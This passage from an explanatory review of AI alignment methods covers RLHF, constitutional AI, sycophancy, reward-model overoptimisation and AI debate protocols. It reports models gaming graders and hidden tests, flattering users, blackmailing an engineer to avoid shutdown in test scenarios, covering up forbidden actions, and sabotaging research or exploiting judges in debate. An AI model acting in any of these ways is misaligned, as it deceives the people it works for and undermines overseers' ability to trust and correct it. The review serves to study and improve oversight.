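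Bengio expects the design to cost no more than present methods and perhaps to work better. Wiblin was sceptical, because AI companies would presumably have invested in it if that were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their existing systems. He may well be right, but the design would still carry a safety tax, because a company would have to take staff away from its current models to test it, even if the finished system cost no more to run.

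The other difficulty is time. By the spring of 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million, while Wiblin reported that a model comparable to the best commercial ones would need billions. In September the governments of Canada and Germany promised more, and LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. Bengio accepts that this may come too late, but thinks even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies the attempt.

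## Training on human and AI feedback

Bengio's rules for Scientist AI would exclude training on human and AI feedback, the method that turned language models into useful assistants. Developers have trained nearly every deployed model partly on judgements of its answers by people, other AI systems or both. They have done so on a large scale since about 2022, long enough to test some of the critics' predictions.

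### How the training works

Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model has no default personality and imitates whoever seems to have written the text it is given. Developers usually fine-tune it on sample conversations before they begin reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

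The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. Raters find this easier than giving marks, since two people who disagree about whether an answer deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 may still agree that it beats another. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry turns two scores into a prediction:

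P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the procedure moves the two scores closer together.

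The reward model then replaces the raters. The language model writes a large number of answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point, developers subtract a penalty:

training reward = r(answer) − β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become 20 times as likely incurs a penalty of about 3β. The logarithm's average over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

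In a variant called constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, an AI system does much of the judging. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces the principles Anthropic published in 2023 to the UN Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and Anthropic's own research. It stresses that such a constitution is an input to training and doesn't describe how the finished model will behave.

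### What its inventors promised

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, which would have been hard to get right. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They reported that raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

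In *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022, OpenAI wrote that it didn't expect RLHF to be sufficient to align artificial general intelligence, but regarded it as a building block for methods that might be. Critics who object that RLHF would fail on superhuman systems therefore agree with its developers. The objection is still serious if companies keep relying on RLHF as their systems approach that level.

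### Rewarding what looks right

The earliest warning about training on human feedback came from its inventors. OpenAI's June 2017 post announcing the method described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, because raters rewarded it when it appeared to be grasping the ball. In September 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted more generally, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, that training on human approval might produce "sycophants", models that pursue approval even where it conflicts with the person's interests.

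*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) traced sycophancy to human ratings. In a large set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the features that best predicted which answer a rater would choose. A reward model trained on such comparisons learns this preference too. The one used for Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred an answer that endorsed the user's misconception to a plain correction 95 per cent of the time, though it chose the correction more often when it came with an explanation.

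The best-known failure followed on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

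This prediction held. The trial also measured what users liked, so it shared the new reward's bias and couldn't expose it. But OpenAI's explanation also supports the defenders, because the older reward signal was feedback too and had been limiting the behaviour. More careful feedback can evidently reduce sycophancy, if someone checks for it.

### Exploiting errors in the score

Raters' biases would cause trouble even if the reward model copied their judgement perfectly, and the model also makes errors in copying it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues predicted that such errors would matter, because a reward that depends on abstract concepts would probably need a learned model to recognise them, and an agent could look for inputs on which that model was wrong.

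Training can amplify a small error in the reward model. With unlimited training, the model would give each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Suppose that a flawed answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the reward model scores it one point above all the others, which are equally good. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the flawed answer's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, raising its probability to about 69 per cent. With β at 1, its probability would stay below 1 in 3,000, but the model would also learn much less from the correct scores.

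Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022). Studying it with people would have required an enormous number of ratings, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against each one. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

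Their simplest method generated n answers and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest. The true score then followed a curve:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, choosing from 10 answers gains 0.83, choosing from 100 gains 1.00, and choosing from 10,000 gains only 0.81. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with ln d in place of the last d. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A stronger KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping sooner, and didn't improve the best true score available at a given distance from the starting model.

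The models in this experiment were tiny by present standards, and the stand-in for the human had no human weaknesses. The practical lesson was to stop optimising early and update the reward model. Developers can do this as long as they notice the decline, which requires a better measure than the score they are optimising.

Since then, developers have moved much of their reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can mark, such as passing software tests. A model can't pass these tests through flattery, but it may be able to exploit them because they can be incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's hidden tests contained. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

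A model may cheat because it has learned a few tricks, or because it has learned to work out what its grader wants. The second habit would carry over to unfamiliar graders. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 described earlier, which included the promise-breaking task, tried to detect this habit. Højmark and colleagues also used choices that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. In one set of invented documents, the grader favoured one style and users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law favoured the other. A second set reversed these preferences.

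They did this with four saved versions from the training run, making 36 copies of each and averaging the results over 14 coding tasks. Late versions sided with the grader more than early ones did, against every rival. The preference changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership or the law, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others.

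The method also partly failed when Højmark and colleagues tested it on models trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tasks. They attribute this to weak training, which did not fully overcome the base model's existing tendency to favour the grader.

Models that others had trained to cheat shifted further towards the grader's preferences than the original models did. On one style choice, a cheating version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Kimi K2.5, another open model, showed a smaller increase, from 2 points to 15.

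It is unclear how general this effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji reports failing to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. That was a course project on one model, but it suggests that training on automatic marks need not produce a model that tries to please its grader. The o3 versions also came from a run without safety training, and their grader was a program. They show what strong optimisation against a score can do, but are weaker evidence about models whose training includes a lot of human feedback.

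An early theory, the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, implies that more varied training favours thinking about reward. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 practice runs evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets 10. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000 runs, however they are divided. In the toy model, enough variety lets this strategy outcompete narrower tricks even if it was very rare at the start.

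Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It makes the same prediction about variety when the amount of compute is fixed. This is a problem for developers, who usually respond to a shortcut by adding tasks on which it fails. A model that correctly works out what its grader rewards does well on the added tasks too.

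The 2016 prediction has therefore held for the scores developers optimise, both learned and programmed. The evidence for the stronger claim, that training produces a general drive to satisfy graders, is good for one family of models and mixed for others.

### Carrying good behaviour over to new situations

In June 2019 Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a trained system might acquire a goal that matched its designers' goal only in training. A video-game agent that ran to the right instead of collecting a coin later became the standard small example. For a chatbot, the worry is that good behaviour learned in conversation would not carry over to other settings.

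Early chatbots gave some grounds for the criticism that this training is not robust. Understanding AI reports that in February 2024, users found that one odd message about a supposed new name made Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI, demand worship and threaten them with torture. Microsoft patched the problem within days. An unusual opening message was enough to move the model out of the assistant role it had been trained to play.

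A more serious case arose in 2025, when models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Anthropic's own models and concluded that nothing in the training had rewarded blackmail. Nearly all the feedback training aimed at good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but when acting as an agent, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave in stories. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

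The 2019 paper gave reason to expect something close to this, but a gap in training explains it without assuming a hidden goal. Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
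|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour without reasons helped surprisingly little, even when the examples were very like the tests. The advice data contained no cases in which the AI itself faced temptation, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data and did best on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like cases can also make a problem look solved when it isn't. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than its successors in situations far from that training.

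Much of the improvement from the advice data came from AI feedback. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The experiments mostly trained the model to imitate these answers, but the team reported similar effects when it used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. In separate experiments on the base model, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and gains from the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. It is less certain whether such gains survive long training on unrelated tasks. Anthropic did not test this in a more recent project that used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour.

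OpenAI has found that good behaviour learned through reinforcement learning can carry over broadly to other tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the company added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness to its normal training. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in other areas, and harmful fine-tuning did less damage to the trained model than to the original.

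Bad behaviour sometimes spreads just as widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how a model trained to write insecure code began to recommend theft and praise Hitler. Yudkowsky and others saw some hope in this, because a little training on good behaviour might spread just as readily. But in August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic got a different result when they trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. It cheated freely when it expected to be graded. On requests unrelated to grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model unless the researchers told it that it would be graded.

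So the same kind of training can change a model's whole character or only its behaviour in one sort of situation, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. *Training for Alignment* (Eric Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) helps to explain why this matters so much, using an economic model in which someone can train an agent in only some situations and hopes to shift its general bias. If the agent's possible biases are limited and known, the trainer does best to overcorrect, demanding more in training than they want so that behaviour elsewhere ends up about right. If any pattern of bias is possible, training in one situation does not help in another. Optimism about feedback therefore depends on language models having a limited set of characters, learned from human writing, which training can choose between. The blackmail results are more consistent with this assumption than the cheating version of Claude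 is.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) acknowledged that the field lacks a principled understanding of how training history determines behaviour in unfamiliar environments. They tried to find regularities by training simpler agents in more than 100 sequences and testing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, addressed the problem directly in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions that Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions.

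Kutasov and colleagues show that training on well-chosen data can carry over to very different situations. Lindsey's verdict, which came from the same company seven months later, is compatible with that result, because it concerns how often training falls short of it. The 2019 prediction was right that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, but too pessimistic if it meant that training could teach nothing more general than its examples.

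### Judging work beyond the raters' ability

Casper, Davies and colleagues collected the objections in July 2023, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They separated problems that better practice could solve from those that would remain however well developers applied the method, and put people's inability to evaluate difficult work in the second group. If raters can't tell a correct proof from a persuasive wrong one, their choices won't train the reward model to score the correct one higher, and hiring more raters of the same ability won't help.

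In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with tasks that had known answers. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to make more plausible arguments for wrong answers and to write programs that were harder to check.

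These raters were short of time, and with a day for each program they would have caught many more errors. The experiment confirms that training exploits the limits of whoever is judging, but paying these raters to spend longer could have removed their limits. The prediction is most worrying for work that no person could judge however long they had, and it remains untested there. Researchers can't easily count the errors that everyone misses, so they can only imitate the problem by giving weak raters tasks whose answers someone else knows.

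Replacing human judges with AI still leaves the problem of judging well, because the AI may share the blind spots of the model being trained. Kutasov and colleagues found a mild case of this when they used Anthropic's reward model to select good examples for the blackmail problem. The result was even worse than when they simply told another model to discard bad behaviour. They thought the reward model, much like Claude itself, was poor at judging what was appropriate in that setting.

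Raters could also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could. Developers' tests have a related weakness, since a model may recognise them and behave better than it would in real use. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. These findings are reassuring about behaviour that people can recognise as bad.

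Hubinger, whose 2019 paper had warned about generalisation, now draws much the same distinction between present and future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub (2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. Defenders of feedback can fairly count his assessment of current models as a success, since a critic who expected the method to fail outright would not have predicted it.

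They can also point to ways of helping raters judge better. In 2024 OpenAI used RLHF to train a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of human experts 63 per cent of the time, although it also reported some errors that didn't exist. Such a critic can help a rater judge harder work, as long as the rater can tell real errors from invented ones. Debate between AI systems extends this idea by adding a second system that argues against the critic.

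## Having AI systems debate before a human judge

A rater who uses a critic such as CriticGPT still has to decide whether its criticisms are right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having another system answer the critic, with the two replying to each other until their disagreement comes down to something a person can judge.

In the basic game, two copies of a model see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each copy for winning. In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One copy says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows only this line of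 argument, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the summer temperatures. If both copies play well, each makes its best objection, so a single line of argument is good evidence of how a full discussion would have ended.

Developers can train a reward model on people's verdicts, so people don't have to judge every debate. The finished system can also answer without debating first. Debate is meant to make honesty the winning strategy during training, which will work only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regarded this as a question for experiments. In their small test, two programs disagreed about which digit a handwritten image showed, and revealed single pixels to a third program that acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. But the test favoured honesty, since a debater couldn't lie about what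 a pixel looked like.

### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues also worked out what debate could achieve in principle. They replaced the human judge with a program that can do only quick calculations and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would take longer than the age of the universe to do so.

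Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion. The judge can't check a total directly. The first debater states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the second debater picks that half. They then repeat the process on that half. After 40 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can expose the false claim by checking whether that number is prime.

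The judge has to look at very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of points a judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size. The second debater has a much harder job, because it must work out which half contains the error, and in the first round that might mean testing half a trillion numbers. The proof doesn't count this work because it assumes unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

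### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported on tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano designed a rule that lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. They had no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater divides a false claim into many plausible steps and neither debater can tell which step is wrong.

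Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to find the factors, and no known method can do that in a practical amount of time. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work in a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust it. However, they could construct arguments with the same weakness for all the physics questions they were studying.

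Suppose a dishonest debater offers 1,000 plausible steps, all of which must be true for the argument to work, and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step. The judge has time to check one step, picks it at random and finds that it is correct, as will happen 999 times in 1,000. If the judge had thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, the probability that it is sound rises from 50 per cent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999), or about 50.03 per cent. More checks help only slowly:

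| Steps checked, all correct | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.03% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 500 | 66.7% |
| 950 | 95.2% |

If the judge rejected any argument that the other debater says contains an error, even when that debater can't point to it, a dishonest debater could defeat a sound argument of 1,000 steps by claiming it contains one. To the judge, this debate would look almost identical to one in which the argument really is flawed. Checking every step would take too long, and it might not help if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects one correct step in 100 would find about ten "errors" in the sound argument.

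Some long arguments don't have this weakness. If an argument fails only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong, 20 random checks will expose a failed argument about 88 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments small enough or robust enough for random checks to work. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. An expert is often right because of long experience, which may not translate into steps a layperson can check. The same may be true of an AI system that has learned from an enormous number of examples.

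### Two repaired protocols

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) made the honest debater's job easier by requiring a complete written argument. The first debater writes out every step in enough detail that a person with plenty of time could check it. The second searches the steps for an error, and the judge checks only the step it picks. If all 1,000 steps are simple enough to check, an honest debater can find the false one by going through them in order.

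Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with an unlimited amount. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. They also proved results for judges whose answers vary at random, and checked the main theorem for that case with the proof checker Lean.

The added assumption is that the system can write such an argument. A claim that a number has no factors in an enormous range would not count as a step, because a person couldn't check it without a huge number of divisions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short for an AI may be impossibly long in a form that people can check. If the version for people had the cube of the number of steps in the AI's version, for example, 1,000 steps would become a billion.

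Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid writing everything out. One debater, the prover, divides the question into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that the judge can decide. If the prover said that the last probability, p, was too low, its reward for that round is

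reward = truth − p

where truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the prover said that p was too high, the sign is reversed.

In a simplified version with all 1,000 steps in one round, the estimator assigns each step a 0.999 probability of being true but judges the conclusion false, because one of the steps must be. If the prover picks a step at random and objects that 0.999 is too low, it gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. Its average gain is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0. The prover can gain on average only if it can predict where the error is better than the estimator can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can prevent this with computing power comparable to the prover's, as long as each claim has only a few parts. For a claim with q parts, the computation required includes a factor of q times 8 to the power of q. This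 factor is 128 for two parts and about 10 billion for ten, so the prover would have to divide the 1,000 steps over several rounds.

The added assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of error. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 1,000, because even a 0.001 chance of error in each step could make it certain that one of them is wrong.

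The estimator can therefore give the same probabilities against a sound chain of 1,000 steps, and the prover gains only 0.001 by challenging any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Without stability, a true conclusion may lose, but a false one still can't reliably win. This improves on the original game. But Barnes and Christiano had worried about important decisions that rest on long, delicate arguments, and the new protocol still gives people no way to confirm such arguments. The prover must also be able to answer every smaller question it raises. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

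### Debates about a text the judge can't see

These proofs don't show whether debate helps actual judges, and the first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one written argument for each of two answers. A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did no better than without arguments.

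*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with longer debates and experienced debaters, many from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story, but could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

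Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories and verified quotations in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but their debaters were language models. The table shows the judges' accuracy in both studies.

| Study | Judge | Debaters or consultant | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
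| Michael and colleagues | people | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | people | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | language model | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate between GPT-4 models didn't beat consultancy in the earlier study, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40 per cent of the time.

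Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from only a single consultant. The result is good evidence that the truth has an advantage when debaters can support it with genuine quotations.

These results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Both debaters can read the whole story, which is only about 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long, and an honest one can usually find the passage that exposes a lie. The judge has difficulty because they can't see the decisive sentence, and one quotation can solve that. The critics are worried about cases where the judge can see every step and the honest debater still has nothing decisive to quote. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that there might be a strong dishonest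 strategy their debaters hadn't discovered.

### Debates with nothing hidden

The benefits are smaller when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of 128 questions, including mathematics, programming and logic. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were mostly weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But when no text was hidden from the judges, weaker judges did little or no better with a debate than by answering alone. Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably easy to beat, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

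Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of models. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

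Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding helps explain why the results have varied so much. A programming critic can also show the judge an input on which the program fails, whereas an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no such evidence to offer.

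Human judges may benefit more from debate than model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 human participants. The questions covered scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single AI adviser didn't help. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance.

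The gain for people is encouraging, but there were only two answers, so more than four in ten judges still chose the false one after the debate. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their own statistical test does not support a real difference. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had earlier studied judges with strong and differing views, using 121 claims about COVID-19. Prior beliefs are only one weakness a debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges, and points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

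### Training systems to win

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, although the proposal is about training. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used reading-comprehension questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve the problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its answer, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

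Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising, much as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments on reward models. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The slower decline matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

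The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms, which the judge favoured, and soon won on almost every problem, including many that the solver must have got right. This meant that, with that judge, it was easier to tell a lie than to refute one. Limiting each criticism to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. In similar experiments the same year, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

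### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true for debate training to make a system safe. It outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The imagined system is slightly more capable than people and does AI research inside a company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends out a report, and starts afresh after the developers reset the data centre.

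They argue that training has brought the system close to the best possible play, so it makes few errors. Continued training during use keeps errors too rare for the system to do unacceptable harm. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in a run and one in 1,000 is bad. If successful sabotage requires 100 bad actions, the system will have only about ten, too few even if it coordinates them perfectly.

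Buhl and colleagues list several premises that nobody has yet established. They don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. The case also needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and for this they relied on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished. The theorem published since supports this premise, but the protocol is useful only if most of the relevant questions have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that they do. They also listed whether obfuscated arguments would appear in AI debates as an open question for experiments.

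Another premise is that step-by-step argument leads to the truth. A good researcher's sense of which experiment to run may be hard to defend this way, while a false claim may look sound if a word changes meaning between steps. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano designed to prevent this. Human judgements must also be free of large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the system would learn to exploit a shared bias. Buhl and colleagues expected this premise to be one of the hardest to establish, and the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments give little reason to doubt this.

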